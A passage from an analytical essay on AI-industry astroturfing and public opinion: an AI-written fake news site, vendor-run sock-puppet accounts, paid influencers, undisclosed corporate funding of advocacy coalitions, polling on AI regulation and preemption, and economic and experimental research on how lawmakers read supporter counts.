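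The site's code is better evidence, because any visitor could read it. It included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for background information for the AI to use, and references to an "AI interviewer". A public database on the site also recorded how each article was edited. For half of the articles, the review took 44 seconds or less from the first correction to the last. The automated reviewer marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the operators published them anyway.

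The people quoted on the site were often real, and Johnston found that many of their remarks came from text already on the web. But Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he called a group of independent journalists, though he had probably answered a program's questions. Acutus invented the reporters, and the names of real experts made those reporters more believable.

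Johnston connected the site, Acutus, to Leading the Future. He found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus articles supported causes that mattered to Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection to him. Novus listed as a client Targeted Victory, the consulting firm that Leading the Future's Zac Moffatt co-founded. About 15% of the site's articles concerned AI, and they tended to repeat the super PAC's arguments.

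That chain of connections suggests that the super PAC is funding the site but doesn't prove it. Targeted Victory has many clients, so a firm that works for it may not be working for the super PAC. Johnston was right to write only that the super PAC "appears" to be funding the site.

The super PAC, Leading the Future, replied in a statement quoted by Obsolete that it had not known about Acutus, that a vendor seemed to have used the site "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This strengthens the connection by confirming that one of its contractors used Acutus, but it does not confirm that the super PAC's money paid for the site or that anyone at the super PAC had asked for the articles. Some later accounts did not make this distinction. The Tech Oversight Project, for example, wrote about a week later that Leading the Future "was behind" the site.

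Johnston thought more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy. These favoured drug manufacturers, crypto firms, property groups and Republican Senate candidates as well as data centres. If Acutus had paying customers, the AI network was probably one of several.

Few people seem to have read the site, but it allowed AI companies' web crawlers to collect its articles, so its claims could reach people through chatbots' answers. Its emails could also do harm even if nobody read the articles. For an article about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had made a remark about people burning down data centres, Acutus asked the clients of his video consulting firm whether they intended to keep working with him.

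### The accounts on X

Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked "doomers", a critics' term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and "John Doomer" posed as one. According to Obsolete, the second account predicted an AI apocalypse within a year and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the cooling systems of their data centres. Two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, it posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911".

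In early June, days after OpenAI had publicly criticised astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor it used ran several of the anonymous accounts that the two journalists had exposed. The admission does not establish what the group had asked the vendor to do or who had seen the posts.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* reports that almost nobody amplified the accounts except people affiliated with the super PAC, including Vlasto. If so, he had seen some of the material, although people often share posts without knowing who wrote them. The limited amplification also suggests that the accounts had a small audience. The newsletter's title goes too far, since there is no public evidence that the super PAC knowingly paid for calls to violence.

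An invented opponent can do more damage than an invented supporter, who only adds one name to a total. The John Doomer account presented a menacing figure as a critic of AI companies at a time when people associated with the super PAC were blaming menacing language for the attack on Altman. Anyone who believed the account was real had a reason to think worse of real campaigners, though none of them had written it.

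The network had blamed a vendor for two deceptions in about six weeks. Both explanations may be true. The sponsors of the net neutrality comments apparently did not know what their suppliers were doing either. But after Acutus, Leading the Future had a clear warning about its contractors.

### Other campaigns that helped AI companies

The Midas Project's news site, Model Republic, found a larger influencer operation in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 people on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI over more than a year. Its author, Philip Dowdell, looked for shortened links that passed through the same tracking address before reaching an article. He connected the address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for each "conversion", such as a click, sign-up or donation.

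Many of the tracked links led to web addresses that named Urban Legend as the source of the visitor, which is good evidence of the firm's involvement. The evidence about its clients is much weaker. One post was labelled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI, but most disclosed nothing, and Urban Legend declined to comment. The clients cannot all have wanted the same thing. Many of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke", which a network part-funded by OpenAI's president had little reason to pay for, and others defended sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI, so someone on the safety side may have hired the firm too.

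Urban Legend pays influencers for each sign-up, and a firm that does this can supply an advocacy group with names at a cost that no ad library would record. There is no evidence that Build American AI bought names for its supporter list this way, but the possibility is another reason to treat the ad libraries' totals as a minimum.

Matching wording is weaker evidence than matching links. In January, a group of right-wing influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a Republican bill that would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips, within days of each other. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* argued that they were working from the same script, and the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, noted that their posts contained the same errors. Shared errors are good evidence of a common source, but they don't show that anyone was paid, because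 political allies also share talking points for free. Nvidia publicly opposed the bill and so had a motive to organize the posts, but so did others who opposed it.

Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a case from November in which a network of invented people published thousands of posts in support of Nvidia and its chief executive. It traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claimed to have closed. This does not establish who hired the operation. Nvidia benefited from the posts, but an investor in the company or a foreign buyer of its chips might have benefited too.

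### The children's safety coalition

OpenAI's own involvement is clearer in California, where the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked nonprofits to support new protections for children who use AI. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* cites a San Francisco Standard report that OpenAI was funding the coalition without the knowledge of some of the people involved. The coalition's emails did not mention the company. The News International reported that at least two members left over the undisclosed funding, and quoted a nonprofit leader who described "a very grimy feeling".

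OpenAI's interest in the subject was already public. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) had announced that it and OpenAI were merging their rival ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The measure would make companies check users' ages, stop chatbots from fostering emotional dependence in children, and ban advertising aimed at children. A recipient who remembered that announcement might have guessed from the coalition's name that OpenAI was involved. But recipients couldn't tell from OpenAI's public support for the measure that it was also paying for the group that emailed them.

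The omission mattered because child safety groups disagreed about the measure. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in the previous legislative session, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In March the privacy organisation EPIC joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, saying it was too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue (EPIC, 2026). Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, refused to join the coalition once he discovered OpenAI's role. According to Futurism, he said he did not want the company to write the rules for its own dealings with children.

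OpenAI and coalition members replied that they were "fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation", which defends the proposals but not the emails. All these accounts depend on the Standard's reporting, so they are effectively one source, though the departures and Golin's on-the-record statement make it a fairly strong one.

The members were real organisations that presumably agreed with the proposals when they joined. Some then left because of who was paying, although the proposals hadn't changed. It would be useful to know how many of Build American AI's supporters would also leave if an email told them who had funded the ads they answered.

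### China-linked accounts and data centres

The AI industry has also accused its opponents of faking public anger. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described a campaign that the company called "Data Center Bandwagon". People prompting ChatGPT in Chinese had used it to produce English comments and comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills. Posing as Americans, they shared them on X beside links to genuine news stories. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reported that X announced a similar discovery in August.

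| | OpenAI, June 2026 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company found | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts producing posts against data centres | About 200 accounts posting about AI and energy, among some 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts |
| Likely operator | A private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments | Suspected Chinese operators, not further identified |
| Evidence it published | An account of the prompts and of the operators' work reports, with sample posts | A short statement |
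| Effect on the public | Little or no engagement with most posts | Not stated |
| The company's interest | It needs data centres to run its products | Its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that need them |

OpenAI's attribution is plausible because the operators had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on their own work, which described how to build convincing personas and avoid detection. But outsiders cannot check those records, and OpenAI calls the Chinese origin only likely. X gave less evidence. The accounts that posted about AI and energy made up 0.1% of the network X had found, and X did not explain whether they were a dedicated campaign or a sideline in a large spam operation.

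Renée DiResta, who spent years analysing such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, raised this question about X's announcement. She also reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that a Clemson University researcher reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. She has a stake in the subject, since her essay defends the kind of research that her former employer did before political pressure closed it. But figures support her main point, that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Six foreign networks that targeted the 2022 US midterms published 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes.

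Opposition to data centres has domestic causes. In June, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, a Californian city of 62,000 people, approved a permanent ban on them, according to the Tech Oversight Project's newsletter. Two hundred accounts with almost no readers cannot explain that result. The Axios article says that organic opposition is "very real", although its headline credits China with fuelling it.

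Some politicians have nevertheless attributed a larger role to foreign propaganda. In June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against American AI. In its letter, the committee cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of data centre projects in Virginia. That figure reflects the strength of the opposition but doesn't show how much of it, if any, came from abroad.

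Build American AI's contractor ran sock puppets, accounts whose operators pretend to be someone else. That does not make the people who answered the group's ads any less real, just as a complaint about electricity prices does not become insincere because a fake account repeats it.

### Groups that want stricter rules

The organisations that exposed or publicised most of the industry's campaigns have their own reasons for doing so. The Midas Project exists to scrutinise AI companies. Johnston disclosed in his article on Acutus that an anonymous account had targeted him, and he attributes the account to the same political operation. His tip came from Calvin, who opposes Leading the Future. A reader complained under the article that the site should say who funds it, which is a fair request because the site investigates hidden funding.

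The Tech Oversight Project is more directly involved in the political fight. It supported a New York chatbot bill sponsored by Alex Bores, Leading the Future's first target, and released polling against a federal preemption bill. In *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*, it announced that it and 13 other organisations were urging Democrats to disavow the super PAC's endorsements. Its press releases are useful for the reporting they quote but should not settle a disputed point.

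These interests affect which campaigns are exposed more than they affect whether the findings are true. Johnston and Dowdell described code, databases and links that others could examine, and the network conceded that a vendor was involved in two of the cases. Dowdell also reported that Urban Legend's campaigns included three pro-safety articles, which he could have left out. But watchdogs that want stricter rules have little incentive to look for paid influencers or bought mailing lists among their allies. The scarcity of similar findings about AI safety groups is therefore only weak evidence that those groups behave better.

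Public First Action has received $40 million from Anthropic, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns from the midterms. She found that Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs, whose methods closely resembled those of Leading the Future. They praised or criticised President Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach. In Texas, one of them backed a Republican and another a Democrat, in ads that did not mention AI.

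Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, funds Public First Action. The group therefore fits poorly into the dispute between the public and "Big Tech" that campaigners for stricter rules often describe. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules it pays to promote, and it could also gain if they forced competitors to adopt precautions it already takes. The Tech Oversight Project named Anthropic, alongside OpenAI, Meta and Google, as a beneficiary of the preemption bill.

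In June 2025, Common Sense Media publicised a petition with more than 60,000 signatures against a ban on state AI laws. Five named nonprofits and others coordinated it, and ten more groups supported it, including Encode and the national and Californian branches of Tech Oversight. Common Sense Media's announcement did not include how the groups found the signers, what they spent, or whether a person who signed through two organisations was counted twice. Americans for Responsible Innovation was one of the coordinators, so the 25,000 signatures it reported separately may be part of the 60,000.

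The organisers could have collected that many signatures without buying any. They would have needed to email about 4.3 million people at M+R's 1.4% response rate, but they had many mailing lists between them, and Common Sense Media says it reaches more than 150 million users a year. Paid recruitment is also possible, since buying 60,000 new contacts at M+R's average advertising price would have cost about $170,000.

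Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, claimed in the same announcement that "the American people hate the ban". His claim is as sweeping as the "broad public demand" that Build American AI's director had cited for the opposite policy. Sixty thousand signatures represent fewer than one in 4,000 American adults, and people who sign a petition are not a random sample. Both claims need opinion surveys to support them.

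Signing the petition also gave people no control over what its organisers did next. The announcement had accused "giant tech companies" of wanting a free pass, but seven months later Common Sense Media was campaigning with OpenAI for the ballot measure that other child safety groups opposed. The cause was different, and Common Sense Media had not abandoned its position on state laws by working with OpenAI. Still, a signer who wanted to resist the technology industry might have been as surprised as a Build American AI supporter who learned that the group had endorsed a state AI law.

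AI safety donors have also paid for journalism. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported on the Tarbell Center, Transformer's parent organisation. Critics can reasonably ask whether such funding leads newsrooms to publish more stories about the dangers of AI. Unlike Acutus, the Tarbell Center supports real reporters who can be questioned about their work, and its main funders are public. But someone reading one of these reporters' newspaper articles may not know that the reporter has outside funding.

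## What opinion surveys say about public support

A petition with 60,000 signatures and a list of 500,000 supporters count only people in favor. Someone who saw one of Build American AI's ads and disliked the idea could not lower either number, so both can grow whatever most people think.

### Random samples and volunteers

In a probability sample, researchers pick people at random, so every adult has a known chance of selection. The sample then includes opponents of a policy, and people who have never thought about it, in roughly their true proportions. The likely error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country. With *n* people picked at random, a survey percentage will fall within about 98/√*n* points of the true one at least 19 times out of 20.

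The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adults, has a published margin of error of 3.5 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.7 points. The survey's margin is larger because pollsters give extra weight to underrepresented groups, which makes the estimates less precise. In this survey, weighting increased the variance by a factor of 1.68, which increased the margin by a factor of about 1.3, the square root of 1.68.

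The same formula would give the supporter list a margin of error of 0.14 points, but that figure would be meaningless because the people on the list chose to join. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, shows how misleading volunteer samples can be. In an online poll open to anyone, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

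Random samples have a weakness too, since many of the people picked refuse to take part. Weighting corrects for known differences such as age and education, but not for everything. For example, people who distrust technology may be harder to recruit to an online panel.

### The pace of AI and the demand for rules

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted on 24–28 September 2026. 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Another 27% said the pace was about right, according to the Associated Press's story, *Most American think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

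The 8% is less reliable than the 64%. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) is based on interviews that ended on 23 February, the day before Build American AI announced its 500,000 supporters. In it, 63% said "too quickly" but only 2% said "too slowly". Another 16% were "not sure", whereas the three answers in the AP-NORC poll account for almost everyone. Some people who want faster development may hold that view so weakly that they choose "not sure" when they can, although opinion could also have shifted between February and September.

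Roser compared five surveys that used probability samples and asked about AI in different ways. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the share of positive answers varied a great deal. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 9% were more excited than concerned, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% chose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm.

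Most Americans also want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), based on 1,320 adults interviewed between 16 June and 19 July, found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Among Republicans, 58% said too little. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Few Americans share the concern in Build American AI's template letter, which asks Congress to clear away unnecessary regulations.

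Leamer, the group's director, has argued that American leadership in AI appeals to people more as they learn about its benefits. The Annenberg survey supports part of this. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. But how much people had heard about AI made no difference once the researchers accounted for use, which is discouraging for an advertising campaign. Use may also not be what improves opinion, because people who already like AI are presumably more willing to use it.

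### Local data centres

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Annenberg asked whether people would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers" in their area. In February and March 2026, 49% of adults were opposed. By June and July, 61% were opposed, and 44% were strongly opposed. Support fell from 21% to 14%. Each survey has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin for the change between them is about 5 points, and the 12-point rise in opposition is well beyond chance. Opposition among heavy users of AI was 60%, about the same as among almost everyone else.

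Other polls asked different questions and found different levels of opposition. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported in May that seven in ten Americans in a Gallup survey were opposed, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. Gallup asked about an AI data centre, while Annenberg did not mention AI and let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, which 30% did in the spring. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reported less opposition, with 46% opposed and 26% in favour. That poll came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and the consultancy Public First, which is separate from Public First Action. Data centres still ranked last among the ten kinds of development in the poll.

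Build American AI began its data centre campaign six weeks after Annenberg's summer interviews ended, so it was arguing against a majority that had just grown. It could still hope to persuade some people, since *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reported Pew's finding that many Americans were unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them. National surveys are also a poor guide to opinion in the states where the campaign started. Probably only about 80 of Annenberg's 1,320 respondents live in Kansas, Ohio or Wisconsin, too few for a useful estimate even of the three states together.

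### Polls on a national standard

In November 2025, Newsio quoted Leamer as claiming that the public wanted both "congressional action and a uniform national approach to AI". Polls from that month seem either to support his claim or to strongly contradict it.

*National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for TechNet, an association of technology executives, found that seven in ten voters preferred a single national policy. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, ran three polls on it in 2025 and lists them in *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026). In the last, published as *Poll*, opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. YouGov (2025) asked a much larger group a plainer question.

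| Poll | Date and sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | 22–24 November 2025, 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy", or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| YouGov | 26 November 2025, 14,928 adults | The federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI" | No answer above 30% |
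| Institute for Family Studies | November 2025, 1,000 voters | Adding a provision to a military spending bill that "would block states from regulating" AI | 19% support, 57% oppose |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adults | Whether the federal government or the states should "take the lead" on regulating AI | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% not sure |

Public opinion did not swing that far within a month. TechNet's poll made respondents choose between two policies without a "don't know" option, although 16% to 22% gave that answer to most of the poll's statements about state and national rules. The national option also did not mention stopping state regulation. Before choosing, respondents had answered questions about China and other countries overtaking the United States. They then went through about a dozen more items, nearly all favouring national rules,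 and chose again. Support for the national option rose to 75%, the figure TechNet put at the top of its findings. TechNet's *New Poll* (2025) had reported 76% that June, also "after hearing about options".

TechNet changed the wording of the question in one of its headline findings. It reported that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the statement those voters agreed with was about "national security standards", which few people would expect local authorities to set.

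The institute's wording, by contrast, encouraged opposition to preemption. "Block" sounds hostile, and someone could favour preemption but object to putting it in a military spending bill. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* similarly found in May 2025 that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed using the budget bill to stop state regulation for ten years. In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* polled the districts of the two House members behind a preemption bill. It reported that 56% of likely voters in Jay Obernolte's Californian district and 63% in Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district opposed "efforts to weaken" state laws on catastrophic risk. This wording also encourages opposition, because hardly anyone favours weakening a protection, just as hardly anyone favours a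 "patchwork" of laws.

YouGov's question avoided most of these problems. Its five answers drew 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30%, so neither side had a majority, even counting both its strong and mild answers. This suggests that the public has no settled view. However, YouGov and Morning Consult both recruit volunteers to their panels, so a sample of nearly 15,000 is less reliable than its size implies.

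The answers a poll offers affect its results as much as the wording of the question. When TechNet asked whether decisions about AI laws should come from Congress, the president or someone else, 49% chose Congress. A Fox News poll the next month also offered state governments and the technology industry, and 24% chose Congress, slightly fewer than chose either of the added options.

The Annenberg question is the best guide to public opinion on who should regulate AI, because it used a probability sample, neutral wording and a "not sure" option. It gives Leamer some support, since respondents preferred federal leadership to state leadership by more than three to one. But preferring federal leadership doesn't necessarily mean opposing state regulation. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both the federal government and the states to regulate AI, and in TechNet's own poll, 70% agreed that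 national standards could still let states address their residents' concerns.

People who want the federal government to lead on AI do not necessarily want lighter rules. Only 8% of the people in Annenberg's spring survey thought the government had regulated AI too much. Even if all of them wanted federal leadership, they would make up about 15% of those who did. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* describes a July 2026 survey in which voters in political battlegrounds strongly favoured a new federal AI agency and a government safety test for AI models. This is also a national approach, but it is probably different from the one Build American AI's donors wanted.

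Whether people agree with an argument is a poor measure of which policy they prefer. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults the best arguments on both sides. On AI that makes important decisions, between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation. Yet 79% then backed a mandatory government test for such systems. A pollster who stopped after the arguments against regulation could have reported that most Americans feared it.

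None of these polls described a particular federal law and asked whether people would give up their state's laws to get it, which is the trade Congress would have to make. The polls strongly support Leamer's claim that people wanted Congress to act. The evidence that people wanted a uniform approach is weaker, and the evidence that they wanted to block state laws without strong federal rules to replace them is weaker still.

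### The list in proportion

The United States has about 267 million adults, so 500,000 supporters are about 0.2% of them, or roughly 1,150 in each congressional district. If the list did reach one million, the share would be 0.4%. Such small shares don't show that the supporters are insincere. The 8% of adults who think AI is developing too slowly amount to about 21 million people, or 49,000 per district, and Build American AI could find all 500,000 supporters among less than 3% of them. Even Pew's 2% would be more than five million people.

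Half a million sincere supporters could exist whether most of the country agrees or disagrees with them, so the count is almost no evidence of the balance of opinion. For the same reason, critics who cite the 64% as proof that the list must be fake are mistaken.

### Strength of feeling

Surveys are less reliable on how much people care. In the Ipsos survey that Roser cites, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", so strong feelings appear to be mostly negative. But it takes no effort to tell an interviewer that you feel strongly. In Obernolte's district, 43% of respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening the state's catastrophic risk laws. As in the crypto polls, pollsters did not ask them to weigh this against the candidate's other positions.

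Calling a senator shows more commitment than choosing an answer on a screen, but Build American AI has not published how many of its supporters have called one.

### A survey of the people on the list

A survey of a random sample of people on Build American AI's sign-up list could show what they believe. An independent pollster would first remove duplicate entries, then draw names at random and contact those people by email, text and phone. If 1,000 people answered, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If the group had recorded which ad brought in each name, the pollster could draw separate samples of people who had answered ads about China and those who had answered ads against state rules.

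The questionnaire should first ask whether people remember signing up and what they thought they were supporting, before anything in it reminds them. It could then repeat Annenberg's questions word for word, so that supporters' answers could be compared with the public's. It could also ask whether Congress should stop states from enforcing their own AI laws if it passes weaker rules, equally strict rules or none. Further questions would cover calls and letters, and whether people would still want the group to count them as supporters after learning who funded it.

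A low response rate would be the main threat to the survey's accuracy. Suppose that 10% of the sample replied and 80% of those supported preemption. If everyone who didn't reply opposed preemption, true support would be 8%, and if they all favoured it, 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but the people who reply would probably be the keenest. The pollster would need to call a smaller group repeatedly, perhaps offering payment, and see whether reluctant respondents gave different answers. Leading the Future has paid for polling before, so it could afford this work.

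## How lawmakers and the public respond

Lawmakers who hear that Build American AI has half a million supporters must judge how much their own constituents care from that number and from any letters and calls to their offices, because they have no survey of the supporters. Economists have modelled how lawmakers make this judgement, and political scientists have tested parts of it by sending legislators messages and recording how they responded.

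### A model of astroturf lobbying

In *Astroturf*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) model a public official, an interest group and a firm. The official decides how strictly to regulate a project, such as a factory, and wants the strictness to match the harm the project would do. She thinks high and low harm are equally likely. The group knows whether the harm would be high or low, but in either case wants a laxer rule than she would. The firm wants the laxest rule it can get, whatever the harm.

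The firm cannot persuade the official directly, because she knows it would make the same plea no matter what the facts are. The group has the same problem if lobbying is free and its bias is large. But if lobbying takes time and money, the group will lobby only when a strict rule would be a serious mistake from its point of view, so the official can learn something from whether it lobbies.

In the model's notation, *θ* is the harm and *p* the strictness of the rule. The official's loss is (*p* − *θ*)². The group's loss is (*p* − *θ* − *δ*)² plus the cost of lobbying, *l*, if it lobbies. The bias *δ* is negative for a group that wants lax rules. If high and low harm differ by *a*, the group lobbies when harm is low and stays silent when it is high, provided that

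*a*(−2*δ* − *a*) ≤ *l* ≤ *a*(−2*δ* + *a*).

Suppose that low harm is 0, high harm is 2 and the group's bias is −1.5. The limits are then 2 and 10. If lobbying costs 4, the group will lobby when harm is low, because persuading the official reduces its loss by 10. It won't lobby when harm is high, because success is then worth only 2.

If the firm knows that harm is high, it can still secretly pay the group to lobby. It has to contribute only 2 of the 4, because the group also benefits from a lax rule. An official who suspects nothing concludes that harm is low. One who expects such payments learns nothing from the lobbying and chooses a middling rule of 1, unless an audit exposes the payment. Either way, the firm gets a laxer rule than the correct one, which is 2.

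In Lyon and Maxwell's account of astroturfing, the group is real and does want a lax rule. It misleads the official by lobbying when, on its own, it would not have thought the effort worthwhile. By their definition, a campaign can therefore still be astroturfing even if its supporters are sincere.

Their model fits Build American AI only in part. It depends on a hidden payment, but Leading the Future is open about sponsoring the group, though the February announcement didn't mention the advertising. In the model, the interest group also knows something the official doesn't, whereas a person who answered an ad about beating China probably knows no more than a senator about what preemption would do, and can only tell the senator which outcome they prefer. The point about cost applies better, because filling in a form takes almost no effort and a sign-up therefore reveals little about how strongly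 anyone feels.

Lyon and Maxwell prove that the official would be better off if the firm had to disclose what it spent on such lobbying. This holds even where the threat of audits already deters secret payments, because audits cost money. Early drafts of the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 included this requirement, but Congress removed it. Lyon and Maxwell warn that disclosure would not solve every problem. A firm can openly pay a critical group to keep quiet or to lobby every time, and either way the official learns nothing from the group's behaviour. The firm can also reduce the harm just enough that its critics no longer bother to object.

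### What a supporter count should change

An example with invented numbers shows how much a lawmaker should learn from a supporter count. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy has broad support in the country and a 70% chance that its support is thin. A group then announces an impressive number of supporters.

If the group had plenty of money for ads, it would probably have reached the total whether support was broad or thin. Suppose the probability was 0.95 if support was broad and 0.90 if it was thin. The lawmaker multiplies each starting chance by the matching probability, which gives 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 for broad support and 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 for thin support. The new chance of broad support is 0.285 divided by the sum of the two, or about 31%, barely higher than the 30% she started with.

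Unpaid volunteers would have found it much harder to reach the same total. If their probability of reaching it were 0.50 under broad support and 0.05 under thin support, her estimate of the chance that support is broad should rise to 81%.

| What the lawmaker believes about the count | Chance of reaching it if support is broad | Chance of reaching it if support is thin | Her new estimate that support is broad |
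|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising produced it | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Volunteers produced it | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| Either is equally likely | 72.5% | 47.5% | 40% |

The calculation depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on the size of the total. That ratio is about 1.06 for the paid count and 10 for the unpaid one. Nobody knows the true ratio for Build American AI, but the group could have found its half a million supporters among a small fraction of the minority who think AI is developing too slowly. It would therefore have had a good chance of reaching that number even if most of the public disagreed with it.

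A sponsor gains from the word "grassroots" when a lawmaker mistakes the first kind of count for the second, because she is then 81% confident when she should be 31% confident. If she suspects every count, honest groups lose instead. In the last row of the table, volunteers who recruited everyone themselves raise her confidence only to 40%, because she can't tell them from advertisers. The South Carolina legislator who stopped trusting his email after the forged energy letters was in roughly that position.

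A lawmaker would learn more from a group missing its target than from a group reaching it. If a well-funded group spent its money and still fell short, the lawmaker's estimate should drop to about 18%. This is one reason it would be useful to know whether Build American AI ever reached the million supporters it had promised by Memorial Day.

### Paid campaigns and sincere people

The sociologist Edward Walker studied the consultants companies hire to mobilise the public. His book's opening chapter, *Grassroots from the top down* (2014), begins with students at for-profit colleges who campaigned in 2010 against federal rules that could have closed their schools. A college that helped them organise would have been serving its own interests, but the students also had an obvious reason of their own to object.

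Walker writes in *Grassroots for Hire* that Fortune 500 firms use grassroots consultants against regulation and protest, and that some advocacy groups now hire them to do their organising too. He also argues that paid campaigns succeed for many of the same reasons as citizens' campaigns: they have resources, allies in government and a well-framed message. On this view, a campaign that nobody wants to join will struggle however much it spends.

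Walker objects more to the consultants' choice of real supporters than to the use of fake ones. Writing about a business-funded coalition against soda taxes, Walker explains that consultants look for citizens who are already likely to take part, such as the highly partisan, the better educated and people with a history of activism. Lawmakers already hear plenty from these groups, and such campaigns do little to build lasting ties among the people they recruit.

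A hired firm can also write letters for people who are willing to send them. Lyon and Maxwell quote the head of Davies Communications, a public relations firm, on how his staff produced letters by telephone. The staff asked people whether they would write to an official and, if so, whether they had time. Those who didn't have time could speak to a writer who would compose the letter for them. For an elderly woman, the firm might copy it by hand on "little kitty cat stationery". The woman had agreed to the message and may have meant it, but an official who opened the envelope would have thought she had written the letter herself.

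### Field experiments on legislators

The best evidence that constituents can change votes comes from experiments in two state legislatures. In both, the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with coalitions that were already campaigning for a bill (MSUToday, 2023). Legislators were chosen at random to hear from supporters, so any difference in votes larger than chance would explain must have come from the messages.

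The first experiment, which Bergan published in 2009, took place in New Hampshire. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online essay that reviews this research, reports that legislators received an average of about three emails each and that their support for the bill rose by 20 percentage points. That is a very large effect for three emails, but New Hampshire's legislators represent only about 3,000 people each and may get very little mail. At the same rate per resident, a member of the US House would receive about 750 emails.

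Bergan ran the second experiment with Rick Cole in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law that would make schools adopt policies against bullying. They randomly assigned legislators to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none (Bergan 2015). A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. It then connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. Legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

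Those callers were real constituents, but they had not thought of calling until a paid firm rang them. So the Michigan experiment shows that paid mobilisation can work, at least for a health alliance with a popular cause. It is also a plausible model for Leading the Future's plan of November 2025, which averaged 19 calls per member of Congress, close to the smallest number of calls in the experiment.

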